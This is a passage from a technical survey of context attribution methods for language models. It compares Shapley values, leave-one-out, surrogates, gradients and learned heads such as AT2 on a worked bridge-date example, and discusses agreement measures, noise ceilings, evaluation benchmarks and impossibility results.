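| Target quantity | Shapley values of the log-probability, with sentences deleted |
| Samples and seed | 100 random orders, seed 7 |
| Scores with 95% intervals | A 1.12 (0.77 to 1.47), D 1.20 (no variation) |
| Baseline and steps, for integrated gradients | zero embeddings, 300 steps, and the gap between the scores' total and the change in output |
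| Training, for a learned head | training data, number of ablations, and the spread over several training runs |
| Model | exact version and date of access |
| Numerical settings | BF16, type and number of graphics cards, batch size |

Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how often the ranking changes. For permutation sampling, one can estimate this without more forward passes by drawing 100 orders with replacement from the 100 already measured, recalculating the scores, and repeating this about 1,000 times. In the example above, where A came first among the date sentences in 28 orders, D would outrank A in just under two thirds of the resamples. This would show readers that the order of A and D is uncertain, even though seed 7 always puts D ahead.

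## Do the methods agree on the same answer?

Two deterministic methods can rank the sentences of a prompt differently. In the bridge example, the methods disagree even without noise or approximation.

| Method | What it measures for each sentence | A | B | C | D | Top source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, or the gradient of the multilinear extension at the full prompt | effect of removing it from the full prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | D |
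| Linear surrogate without a penalty | average effect over all subsets of the others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | D |
| Shapley value | average effect over all orders | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.2 | A, B and C tie |
| Adding one sentence to an empty context | effect when nothing else is present | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | A, B and C tie |

Every number in the table is exact. A date sentence's score ranges from 0 to 4 because its effect depends on the other sentences and the methods average over different contexts. D has the same effect in every context, so every method gives it 1.2.

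If every source had a fixed effect, as D does, all four rows would be identical. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this as a sanity check, comparing integrated gradients, SHAP and a third attribution method on a linear classifier whose inputs are internal features of GPT-2 small. The three methods are mathematically identical there, so their rankings match perfectly.

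Interactions can also change the size of the scores without changing their order. Naudot and colleagues give an example with two sources that have a value of 1 together and 0 separately. Removing either source loses all of that value, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1, and the scores sum to 2, twice the sources' joint value. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, so both methods rank the two sources equally.

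### Measures of agreement

**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring sources that two methods have in common. It ignores the order within the top k and the size of the scores. It also tends to rise with k, since two random rankings of n sources share k/n of their top k on average. The related Jaccard index divides the number of shared sources by the number that appear in either top-k list.

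**Rank correlation** is usually measured with Spearman's ρ, the Pearson correlation between the ranks that two methods give to the sources. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It ignores how far apart the scores are, and a swap between two irrelevant sources at the bottom of the ranking counts as much as a swap at the top.

**Sign agreement** is the share of sources to which both methods give the same sign. Some studies count only sources in both top-k lists. The measure ignores order and size, and it can't be used with saliency, which has no sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* therefore compares absolute scores when the classifier is a small neural network, so +0.7 and −0.7 count as the same score.

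In the bridge example, the choice of measure determines which methods appear to agree. The table also includes cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of scores.

| Pair | Same top source? | Spearman's ρ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out and surrogate | yes | 1 | 0.57 |
| Leave-one-out and Shapley | no | −1 | 0.46 |
| Surrogate and Shapley | no | −1 | 0.99 |

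The surrogate has a rank correlation of 1 with leave-one-out and −1 with the Shapley values, but its cosine similarity to the Shapley values is close to 1. The cosine similarity is high because it equals the correlation between the effects that the two lists of scores predict when sentences are deleted at random, each with probability one-half.

Irrelevant sources can hide this disagreement. Adding six sentences about the weather to the prompt, each scoring 0 under every method, would raise the rank correlation between the surrogate and the Shapley values from −1 to 0.90 without changing the scores of A, B, C or D. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* leaves out features with a score of zero to avoid this inflation.

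Scores that are only close to zero can have the opposite effect, because noise randomizes their order. Chlenski and colleagues found Pearson correlations considerably more stable than Spearman's when many scores were near zero. The two can also differ a lot, as in their comparison of perturbation size with unsigned attribution scores, where Spearman's ρ was 0.489 and the squared Pearson correlation was 0.108 (about 0.33 unsquared).

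### Early studies of text classifiers

Much of the literature on disagreement covers older models that classify text rather than generate it. Two such studies from 2022, one by Neely and colleagues and the other by Krishna, Han and colleagues (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*), found consistent disagreement between attribution methods. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) object that neither study accounted for the effect of k.

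Krishna and colleagues set k to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length in their data. With k fixed, the overlap expected by chance depends heavily on the length of each text. Two random rankings would share, on average, 25% of their top 11 words in a 44-word text and 73% in a 15-word text.

To measure the effect of k, Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The inputs came from e-SNLI and averaged 21 tokens. They scored the tokens with six methods. Four were the plain gradient and integrated gradients, each with and without multiplication by the token's embedding. The other two, Partition SHAP and LIME, alter the text, and LIME then fits a linear surrogate.

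The team's measure, agreement@k, first gives each token a relevance, which is the share of the methods that put it in their top k. It then averages the relevance over all tokens that at least one method selected. If two methods share s of their k tokens, the result is

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{2k - s}$$

The lowest possible value for two methods is therefore 0.5. A value of 0.6 means that the methods share only a third of their top tokens, which is less agreement than the number may suggest.

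Partition SHAP and LIME agreed most, particularly for small k. All pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient × input were in the lowest-agreement group. Krishna and colleagues had found the reverse, with gradient methods agreeing more with each other than methods that alter the text did.

Kamp and colleagues then let k vary by selecting every token that scored higher than both its neighbours and above the average for the text. On average, this selected 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators had highlighted about 4. The new rule slightly raised the agreement of integrated gradients and gradient × input with the other methods. For gradient × input, the summed agreement was 0.10 higher than with a fixed k of 1, 0.02 higher than with a k of 4, and no higher than with a k above 5. So the choice of k can explain only part of the disagreement.

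Studies that compare attribution scores with human highlights also contradict each other. Kamp and colleagues cite one study in which methods that alter the text matched the highlights more closely than gradient methods did, and another with the opposite result. They warn against generalising across models, datasets and tasks, and their own results come from a single model and task.

### Rankings of internal components

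Several comparisons from 2026 use large language models, but they rank internal components rather than words or sentences. Arora and colleagues compared the ranking from Matryoshka attribution with those from other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers several tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of the model that process each token separately between attention steps).

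Matryoshka attribution gave rankings similar to those of the stronger methods, including AttnLRP, expected gradients, learned masks, and interventions that replace one component at a time. It disagreed with the weaker gradient methods about the MLP blocks but not about the attention heads. On the benchmark's validation tasks, input × gradient, one of the weaker methods, averaged 0.46, compared with about 1.3 for AttnLRP and expected gradients and 2.06 for Matryoshka attribution. A random ranking gets about 0.25.

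The similar rankings are encouraging because they came from different kinds of methods, based on gradients, interventions and training. But the rankings describe whole datasets, so two methods could agree on them and still disagree about a particular answer.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) examines methods that choose which parts of a network's layers to mask. When each method selected 30%, the attribution methods, which included LRP and integrated gradients, had an average Jaccard index of 0.63 to 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so two methods shared about 77% to 81% of their selections. Random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.18.

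*reward-lens* (2026) reports much lower agreement for reward models, which score the responses of language models. It ranks 64 components by how much each one contributes to the final score, and again by how much the score changes when a patch replaces that component's output. It compares the two rankings on six quality dimensions, using one pair of responses for each. No rank correlation exceeded 0.3, and three were negative, including the only two that were statistically significant.

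*reward-lens* attributes the difference to redundancy. Late MLP blocks contribute a lot to the score, but other paths compensate when one of them is missing. Early layers contribute little directly, but everything after them depends on their output. The two rankings differ for the same reason that the Shapley and leave-one-out scores of sentence A differ. The level of agreement also depends on the correlation measure. For one dimension, the Pearson correlation was 0.42 and Spearman's ρ only 0.125, because a few extreme components can dominate a Pearson correlation over 64 points.

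None of these studies reports how closely gradient methods, sampling methods and learned attribution heads agree on the same generated answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran all three on the same answers when they tested AT2, using the gradient norm as the gradient method. But they measured how well each method predicted the effects of ablations, not how closely the methods agreed with each other.

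One can't deduce how closely two methods agree with each other from how well each predicts the measured effects. If each method's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the measured effects, the correlation between the two sets of predictions could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.

### Units, baselines and aggregation

Methods can also disagree because someone has set them up differently. The unit is one example. If the date sentences A, B and C formed a single paragraph, the score of the bridge answer would be

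$$f = 4 \cdot v_{ABC} + 1.2 \cdot v_D$$

where v_ABC is 1 if the paragraph is present. This formula has no interactions, so all four methods in the first table would give the paragraph 4 and D 1.2. The disagreement was entirely about how to divide the 4 among copies. A comparison that uses paragraphs may therefore find much higher agreement than one that uses sentences, even with the same prompts and methods.

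The baseline can reverse a ranking within a single method, as the half-strength baseline did for integrated gradients.

Two programs could also compute the same token scores but disagree about which sentence matters most because they combine those scores differently. Suppose sentence A has six tokens, one with a score of 0.9 and five with 0, while sentence B has nine tokens with 0.12 each. Adding the scores gives A 0.9 and B 1.08, so B ranks first. Taking either the highest score or the average puts A first.

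Arora and colleagues' validation tasks show how much such settings can matter. Integrated gradients averaged 0.82 with 5 steps and 1.30 with 10, a larger difference than the one between 10-step integrated gradients and AttnLRP. The direction of an intervention mattered even more. Replacing one component in the original run with its value from the counterfactual prompt averaged about 1.15, while starting from the counterfactual run and restoring one component at a time averaged about 0.28, barely better than a random ranking. These two interventions correspond to the first and last rows of the bridge table, removing a sentence from the full prompt and adding one to an empty context.

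### How noise lowers measured agreement

The run-to-run variation of a sampling method limits how well any other method can match it. Write the scores of one run as X = T + E, where T is the exact value for each source and E is independent noise. Two runs share T but not E, so their correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Let Y be the scores of a deterministic method. The noise has nothing to do with Y, so it only weakens the correlation:

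$$\mathrm{corr}(Y, X) = \mathrm{corr}(Y, T) \cdot \sqrt{r}$$

If two sampling runs have a correlation of 0.64, a deterministic method can have a correlation of at most √0.64 = 0.8 with either run, even if it computes T exactly. This limit, called the noise ceiling, holds on average, so a single small comparison can exceed it by chance. It applies to Pearson correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations.

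A measured correlation of 0.6 should therefore be compared with 0.8, not 1. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives an estimated noise-free correlation of 0.75. If both methods are noisy, the ceiling is √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated runs of each method. If r₁ is 0.64 and r₂ is 0.81, the ceiling falls to 0.72.

For the bridge prompt, one can calculate the ceiling for permutation sampling from the known variances.

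| Random orders per run | Average correlation between two runs | Ceiling for a deterministic method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 770 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 1,100 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The ceiling is low because the exact values, 1.33 and 1.2, are so close that a little noise hides the difference. If one source had mattered far more than the others, 100 orders would have given a much higher ceiling.

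Noise also makes real disagreement look milder. The exact regression weights have a correlation of −1 with the exact Shapley values, but if the Shapley values were estimated from a single run of 100 sampled orders, the average correlation would be −0.44. A researcher might take this for moderate disagreement when the exact rankings are opposite.

Naudot and colleagues could have compared their noisy reference scores with scores from a second run to find out how much of the difference between the reference and the faster variants was noise.

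### A fair comparison

A test of agreement between the three families would need to hold everything constant except the method:

1. Use one model and one fixed response for each prompt, and explain the same output with every method. If one method explains "12" and another explains the whole answer, they can disagree without either being wrong.
2. Choose the sources in advance, and use one rule to turn token scores into source scores.
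3. Use the same removal rule for the sampling method and for training the learned head, and give the gradient method a baseline that matches it as closely as possible. If sampling deletes sentences while the gradient method uses zero embeddings, measure f for both versions of the empty context and report the gap.
4. State the target quantity of each method. Compare methods with different targets separately from those with the same one.
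5. Run each sampling method at least twice on every answer, train the learned head several times on different ablations, and report the noise ceiling with each correlation.
6. Report top-k overlap with its chance level as well as a rank correlation, with and without sources that score close to zero.

Calculating agreement for each answer and then averaging is also better than pooling all the scores. Pooling can make two methods appear to agree simply because both give larger scores to some prompts than to others. Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by centring the scores within each prompt, which changed each of their median squared correlations by at most 0.05.

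Part of the test should use short prompts, where exact values can be computed. For a ten-sentence prompt, measuring f on all 1,024 subsets gives the exact leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and regression weights. Sixty such prompts would take about 61,000 forward passes, slightly fewer than AT2 needed for training. The researchers could then separate the two causes of disagreement. The difference between the exact Shapley values and the exact regression weights comes from the choice of target, while the difference between a method's scores and its own exact target is error.

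### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

Methods can agree because they share an assumption. In the earlier example, deleting D leaves awkward text that lowers f by 0.5. If that happens, leave-one-out, unpenalised regression and permutation sampling all give D the same inflated score, and an attribution head trained on such deletions would learn it too. Their agreement would not show whether the extra 0.5 came from the content of D.

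Learned heads such as AT2 need particular care because they are trained on ablations. If AT2 agrees with a surrogate fitted to new ablations, it has learned to predict the effects of removals outside its training data. This is useful, but it doesn't independently confirm that removing text is the right way to measure influence. Agreement between an ablation method and AttnLRP would be stronger evidence, since AttnLRP doesn't remove any text and its errors have different causes.

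*Faithfulness to Refusal* compares attribution methods and also simple selectors based on statistics such as the size of a network's weights. On the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the simple selectors agreed with each other more than the attribution methods did, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.72. The paper explains this by an obvious pattern in the sizes of the attention weights, which all the simple selectors picked up. Their agreement was lower in Llama's MLP layers (0.44) and on Qwen3-8B (0.49 for attention layers and 0.37 for MLP layers).

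A method's benchmark scores can also rise as its rankings agree less with another method's. Matryoshka attribution's first training step can resemble integrated gradients, so some early similarity between the two is expected by design. On an addition task, Arora and colleagues found that low learning rates produced rankings close to those of integrated gradients, while higher learning rates produced less similar rankings and higher benchmark scores.

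If the methods are meant to estimate the same quantity for the same sources and removal rule, disagreement can be easier to interpret. When their scores differ by more than noise can explain, at least one method is wrong.

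## When the methods disagree, how can we tell which is right?

The correct attribution scores for a real answer are unknown, so researchers judge methods by what their scores predict. Most comparisons of context attribution use the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which both test the scores by removing text from the prompt. Other tests rewrite the text, hide a known fact in a long document, or compare the scores with annotations of where a statement came from. These tests can favour different scores even for the bridge answer.

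### Top-k drop and LDS on the bridge prompt

Let τ be a list of scores, and let v(τ, k) be the vector that removes the k highest-scoring sources and keeps the rest. The top-k drop is

$$\mathrm{drop}_k(\tau) = f(1, \dots, 1) - f(v(\tau, k))$$

For the LDS, one draws random ablation vectors v₁ to v_m, measures f for each, and predicts each result by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between the measurements and the predictions:

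$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\bigl(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\tau \cdot v_1, \dots, \tau \cdot v_m\}\bigr)$$

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation, so the result is the same whether f is a probability, its logarithm or its logit.

The Shapley values for the bridge prompt are 1.33 each for A, B and C, and 1.2 for D. Removing A, one of the three tied top sources, leaves f at 5.2, so the top-1 drop is 0. Removing A and B also changes nothing, but removing all three date sentences lowers f to 1.2, a top-3 drop of 4. The LDS can use all 16 subsets instead of a random sample. The f predicted from the Shapley values is higher for A with B (2.67) than for A with D (2.53), but the measured values are 4.0 and 5.2. Reversals like this one lower the LDS to 0.58.

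| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top-1 drop | Top-2 drop | Top-3 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 1.2) | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.58 |
| Unpenalised surrogate (1, 1, 1, 1.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| Leave-one-out (0, 0, 0, 1.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.74 |
| Equal scores (1, 1, 1, 1), ties broken at random | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.72 |

The Shapley values have the worst top-1 drop and the best top-3 drop. No ranking could be best at both, because the most damaging single removal is D and the most damaging set of three is A, B and C. The surrogate has the highest LDS in the table, but its LDS would rise to 0.85 if D's score were increased to between two and three times that of each date sentence.

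The last row shows that the LDS can be misleading. Equal scores contain no information about the sentences, but they reach 0.72 because f tends to rise with the number of sentences that remain. They would do much worse in a long context with only a few relevant sentences. The results also depend on the choice of correlation. With Pearson's correlation instead of Spearman's, the Shapley values would get 0.72 and the leave-one-out scores only 0.41.

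### Removal tests and methods built on removal

Some methods come close to optimising these measures directly. Exact leave-one-out scores have the largest possible top-1 drop because they rank first the source whose removal lowers f most. ContextCite fits its weights to the effects of random ablations, and AT2 trains its coefficients to predict those effects. Testing on new ablations rules out mere memorisation of the old ones, but a method fitted to the same kind of measurement still has an advantage over one that wasn't.

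*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* raises this objection against both measures. In its main comparison of four methods on three models and three datasets, ContextCite had the highest LDS in every case, with scores from 0.77 to 0.97. The top-1 drop results fit the objection less well. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out effects, led on both Qwen3 models but scored below ContextCite on Llama-3-8B for all three datasets. Exact leave-one-out scores could not do worse than ContextCite on this measure, so the shortfall must come from AttriBoT's approximations or from some difference in how the two methods were set up.

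Removal can also produce text unlike the model's usual input. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often this happens with sentences from film reviews. They counted an altered sentence as unusual if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences, so about 1% of unaltered sentences would also count. They altered 10% to 50% of the tokens, starting with those that an attribution method ranked highest. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

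| How they altered the tokens | Unusual to instruction-tuned Gemma-2b | Unusual to Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting them | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Hiding them from attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Replacing them with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Having a second model rewrite them | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The second row is relevant to AT2 because its training hides half of the tokens in this way. Deleting whole sentences from a long document probably does less damage than deleting half the words of a single sentence, so these rates may not apply to ContextCite.

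A good argument for removal tests is that they measure influence directly, if "influence" means contribution in Worledge and colleagues' sense. To find out what happens without sentence A, a user has to give the model a prompt without sentence A, however odd it reads. A method that predicts the result well deserves a high score, even if its designers fitted it to similar results.

The defence applies to claims about deletion, but people often read the scores as claims about information. In the earlier example of awkward text, the extra 0.5 is a real effect of deleting D, but not of losing D's information about dates.

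### Rewriting the text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test avoids most of this unnatural text by having a second model, the editor, fill the masked gaps until the tested model's prediction flips. They trained the editor by masking between 5% and 50% of the tokens in each training text, adding the text's label, and having the editor write out the original. This taught it to fill gaps with words that suit whatever label it gets. In the test, it gets the label that the tested model ranked second. Better attribution methods need less masking to flip the prediction.

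On film reviews, the best attribution methods beat random scores by much less with the instruction-tuned Gemma, which is closer to the models people use, than with the fine-tuned one. With the instruction-tuned model and the smallest editor, the best method masked an average of 40.8% of tokens to change the prediction on short reviews, against 44.8% for random scores, and 41.2% against 45.4% on long reviews. On news topics, random scores needed less masking than any of the six methods. Masking stopped at 50%, so averages this high suggest that many predictions never changed.

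The rankings of attribution methods agreed closely across the three editors. On the instruction-tuned model, the rankings produced by deletion, placeholder tokens and attention masking agreed far less with one another. The editors' closer agreement supports using them to compare attribution methods, although all three learned the task in the same way and could share a bias. An editor might also flip a label by exploiting a shortcut that the tested model relies on. The tests covered only classification.

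Rewriting also tests something different from deletion, because the editor can replace the old evidence with new evidence. Suppose the bridge model switches to "14 May" only when A, B and C all give that date. An editor that follows the Shapley ranking has to rewrite three sentences, while one that follows the surrogate's ranking starts with D and has to rewrite all four. But if the alternative answer is "May 12", rewriting D alone is enough, so the editor rewrites one sentence with the surrogate's ranking and four with the Shapley ranking.

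### Keeping the same number of words

The top-k drop uses only the order of the scores. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two measures that Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024, also use their size. Each score s_i lies between 0 and 1 and serves as a probability. For Soft-NS, token i stays with probability s_i, and otherwise its embedding becomes zero. For Soft-NC, token i stays with probability 1 − s_i, so high-scoring tokens tend to disappear. Let Δ be the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and let Δ₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

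$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS measures whether the high-scoring tokens are enough to preserve the output, and Soft-NC measures how much the output changes without them.

Huang and Chan found that this design favors methods with larger scores, because they keep more words, and keeping more words usually preserves the output better. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four standard gradient methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the gradient methods.

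Their versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise all scores to a common power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.25 average 0.53. If π is 0.7, raising each score to the power ½ gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.7. With this adjustment, every method keeps the same number of words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random draws for each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

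Different scores do best on the two measures when sources repeat each other. Let π be ¼, so that one of the four bridge sentences stays on average, and let f stand in for the Hellinger distance. Giving the whole budget to A always keeps the date, so f is 4. Splitting it equally among A, B and C loses the date in 30% of draws, so f averages 2.8. For removal, giving the budget to A leaves f unchanged, splitting it among the copies lowers f by 0.15, and giving it to D lowers f by 1.2.

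On real models, random scores did surprisingly well under π-Soft-NC. Higher values are better:

- On Llama-3.1-70B, random scores averaged 0.377 over five datasets. This beat integrated gradients (0.366), DeepLIFT (0.370) and input × gradient (0.372), but not saliency (0.385). DeepLIFT is a relative of integrated gradients.
- On single sentences from film reviews, random scores beat all four gradient methods on both smaller models. They had 0.312 against 0.290–0.306 on one model, and 0.466 against 0.374–0.435 on the other.

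Under π-Soft-NS, random scores had the lowest average on all three models, so the gradient scores contain some information about which words preserve the output. Random removal scatters gaps across the text, and π-Soft-NC may partly measure how much these gaps disrupt the model. A value above 1 means partial removal changed the output more than zeroing every token did. On one of the smaller models, all nine methods scored between 1.5 and 2.4 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. These scores dominate that model's average, in which Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, ranks first. Without BoolQ, three other methods rank above it.

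Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test that fixes the attention weights at their values for the original text, so the model can't shift its attention to a replacement when a word is removed. For the bridge prompt, this could help show which copy of the date the model used, which ordinary removal can't do. If the model attended only to A, erasing A's content would lower f even though B and C were still there.

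### A secret message in a long text

One can also build a prompt in which the right answer is known in advance. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated text and asked for the password. The invented names prevent the model from answering from memory. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored the tokens for the word "Yin" and computed

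$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of the system prompt, the secret message and the question}}{\text{total of all scores}}$$

In a test of seven methods on Llama-2-7B, including the gradient norm, input × gradient, TokenSHAP and AT2, more than half of the total score went to irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts. Accuracy fell steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens, and beyond 2,000 several methods had accuracy close to that of a baseline that scores every token equally. At 10,000 tokens, over 90% of the total score could go to irrelevant text. In one example, AT2 gave substantial weight to punctuation and to common words like "the" and "of".

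This is a serious result for anyone who reads the scores as shares of influence, but the measure makes some of the decline inevitable. Suppose 100 relevant tokens score 0.01 each and every irrelevant token scores 0.001. The ranking is perfect at any length, but the hit ratio falls from 71% with 400 irrelevant tokens to 20% with 3,900. The numerator also includes the question's tokens, so a method that put its entire score on the question would get 100% without finding the password.

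Zhang and colleagues assume that the unrelated text has no effect on the answer. Its content plausibly has none, but the text still takes up attention and moves the password further from the question. Measuring f with and without the text would test this.

### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues developed their own method from a variant of this test with three contradictory passwords. The model answered with the first one, "Yin". They then added a number to the attention scores of the second message before the softmax. As they increased this number, the probability of that message's password, "Vin", rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed to "Vin".

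Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) turns this intervention into an attribution method:

1. Give each input token j a bias α_j, shared by all attention heads and layers.
2. Add α_j to every attention score for that token. A bias of 0.7 roughly doubles the token's weight relative to the others.
3. Adjust the biases to make the answer as likely as possible with as small an intervention as possible.
4. Use the size of each bias as the token's score.

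In the hidden-message tests, ABO beat the existing methods by 10–30% in accuracy and remained effective on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. The tests involved no ablation, so methods trained on ablations had no built-in advantage. But the team behind the tests also designed ABO, after seeing how the other methods failed them.

ABO measures how extra attention to a token would help the answer, not how much the token contributed, and for copies the two could differ. The slope at zero bias is the sum of the gradients with respect to a token's attention scores. Edin and colleagues' formula implies that these gradients can vanish for copies, so the slope could be zero for A, B and C when the optimisation starts.

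### Tracing a claim through an agent's conversation

Hidden passwords require one step of retrieval, while *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) tests longer chains. In one example, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depends on the agent's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, which was based on a stated health reason and a database lookup. When an attribution method was applied once to the final claim, it gave the highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation and did not mention insurance.

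Tokengeist traces a claim backwards. It finds the turns with the highest attribution scores for the claim, then attributes those turns in the same way, stopping at text from the user or the system prompt. When it reaches the result of a tool call, such as a database lookup, it moves to the turn in which the agent made the call. Any attribution method can supply the scores.

The benchmark has 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, and each claim has a graph of the turns it is based on. In the table, edge F1 combines the share of the graph's links that a method recovers with the share of the method's links that are right. Span F1 does the same for the words within the turns. All rows use Tokengeist's backward tracing on ConFETTI, one of the two sets of conversations, and the ranges cover four models.

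| Scores from | Edge F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 65.7–73.0 | 45.7–48.2 |
| AT2 | 71.2–73.4 | 47.0–47.6 |
| AttnTrace | 32.2–47.2 | 24.3–35.6 |

ContextCite, with 64 ablations per step, reached an edge F1 of 65.1 to 67.0. Average attention and AT2 did somewhat better, and average attention took about 0.6 seconds per claim, compared with 23 for ContextCite. These results don't show that attention is the better signal in general, because AttnTrace also uses attention weights and did far worse.

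The results also don't show that attention is more faithful to the model. Language models generated the reference graphs, with human review of a sample, and Tang and colleagues note that the graphs may differ from the model's internal causes. In the other set of conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns and smaller models supplied the scores, so the scores could not measure what had influenced GPT-4.1. A method that only compares the meaning of sentences, without reading any model's internals, found 81% of the original sources on ConFETTI once it traced backwards. The benchmark therefore tests something close to corroboration. If several turns repeat a detail, deleting one may change the output little, and ContextCite would then be penalised for missing a turn that the reference graph rightly includes.

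Tang and colleagues also had the smaller models rewrite the agents' turns and then explain their own text. The methods ranked in the same order, but this check covered only claims for which the new conversation preserved the whole chain of evidence.

### When the model already knows the answer

A model that learned the date in training may answer correctly without reading A, B or C. If the model gave "12 May" a probability of 60% with an empty context, the four sentences together could raise f by only 0.42, the difference in log-probability between 60% and 91%. Any method that measures the effect of removing sentences would give them low scores, although they contain the evidence a reader needs.

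*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* deliberately creates this situation. It fine-tunes three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then asks 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from documents used in training and three from documents the model never saw. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning shows how new knowledge affects them.

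The study argues that a fall in likelihood is the wrong test of a passage's value, and uses the accuracy of the model's answers instead. Its two basic measures are

$$\text{Util} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top } k \text{ only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{RmI} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top } k}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

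The subscripts show which passages are in the prompt. If accuracy is 40% with no passages, 60% with all of them, 55% with only the top passages and 52% without the top passages, Util is 0.75 and RmI is 0.4. The study combines the two by taking the square root of their product, which is 0.55 here. On the bridge prompt, A alone would have a Util of 1, because it supplies the date, and an RmI of 0, because B and C still supply the date when A is removed. The combined score would be 0, and it would be 1 only if all three date sentences were removed. D would not affect the score if both ways of writing the date were counted as correct.

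TracLLM, a method that searches long contexts with leave-one-out-style scores, had the best combined score in seven of nine settings, even though ContextCite always had the highest LDS. But the study measured the LDS on other datasets, so the different questions may explain part of the change in ranking. The ratios also look coarse. On Llama-3-8B, nearly all values for three of the four methods are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the passages raised accuracy only slightly and that small changes in accuracy moved the ratios a lot.

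Fine-tuning changed which passages ranked highest. The overlap between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The scores also did not show whether a passage came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study treats a stable ranking as a sign of faithfulness because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after training. But the passage's contribution can shrink. If the model no longer needs the passage, a method that measures the effect of removing it should report a smaller effect. The argument is stronger when it turns to how people use the scores. A low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content, and neither the top-k drop nor the LDS can distinguish the two. A system that discards low-scoring passages could therefore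 delete evidence that a reader needs to check the answer.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some questions about a model, attribution scores can be no more useful than random guessing. The theorem applies to methods that are complete (their scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem also requires the range of possible models to include functions that bend between the baseline and the input, as neural networks can.

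Two models with a single input x show why. In both, the baseline is x = 0 and the actual value is x = 1. The first model's output equals x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires x to have a score of 1 in both models. But lowering x slightly from 1 reduces the first output and increases the second.

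Someone who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart. If they predict a decrease with probability q, they are right with probability q for the first model and 1 − q for the second. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever q is, so on average across the two models, the predictions are no better than a coin toss. The same problem arises in models with many inputs because, by linearity, adding functions of other features doesn't change the score of x.

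The same thing can happen with sentences. Compare the bridge function f with

$$g(v) = \tfrac{4}{3}(v_A + v_B + v_C) + 1.2\, v_D$$

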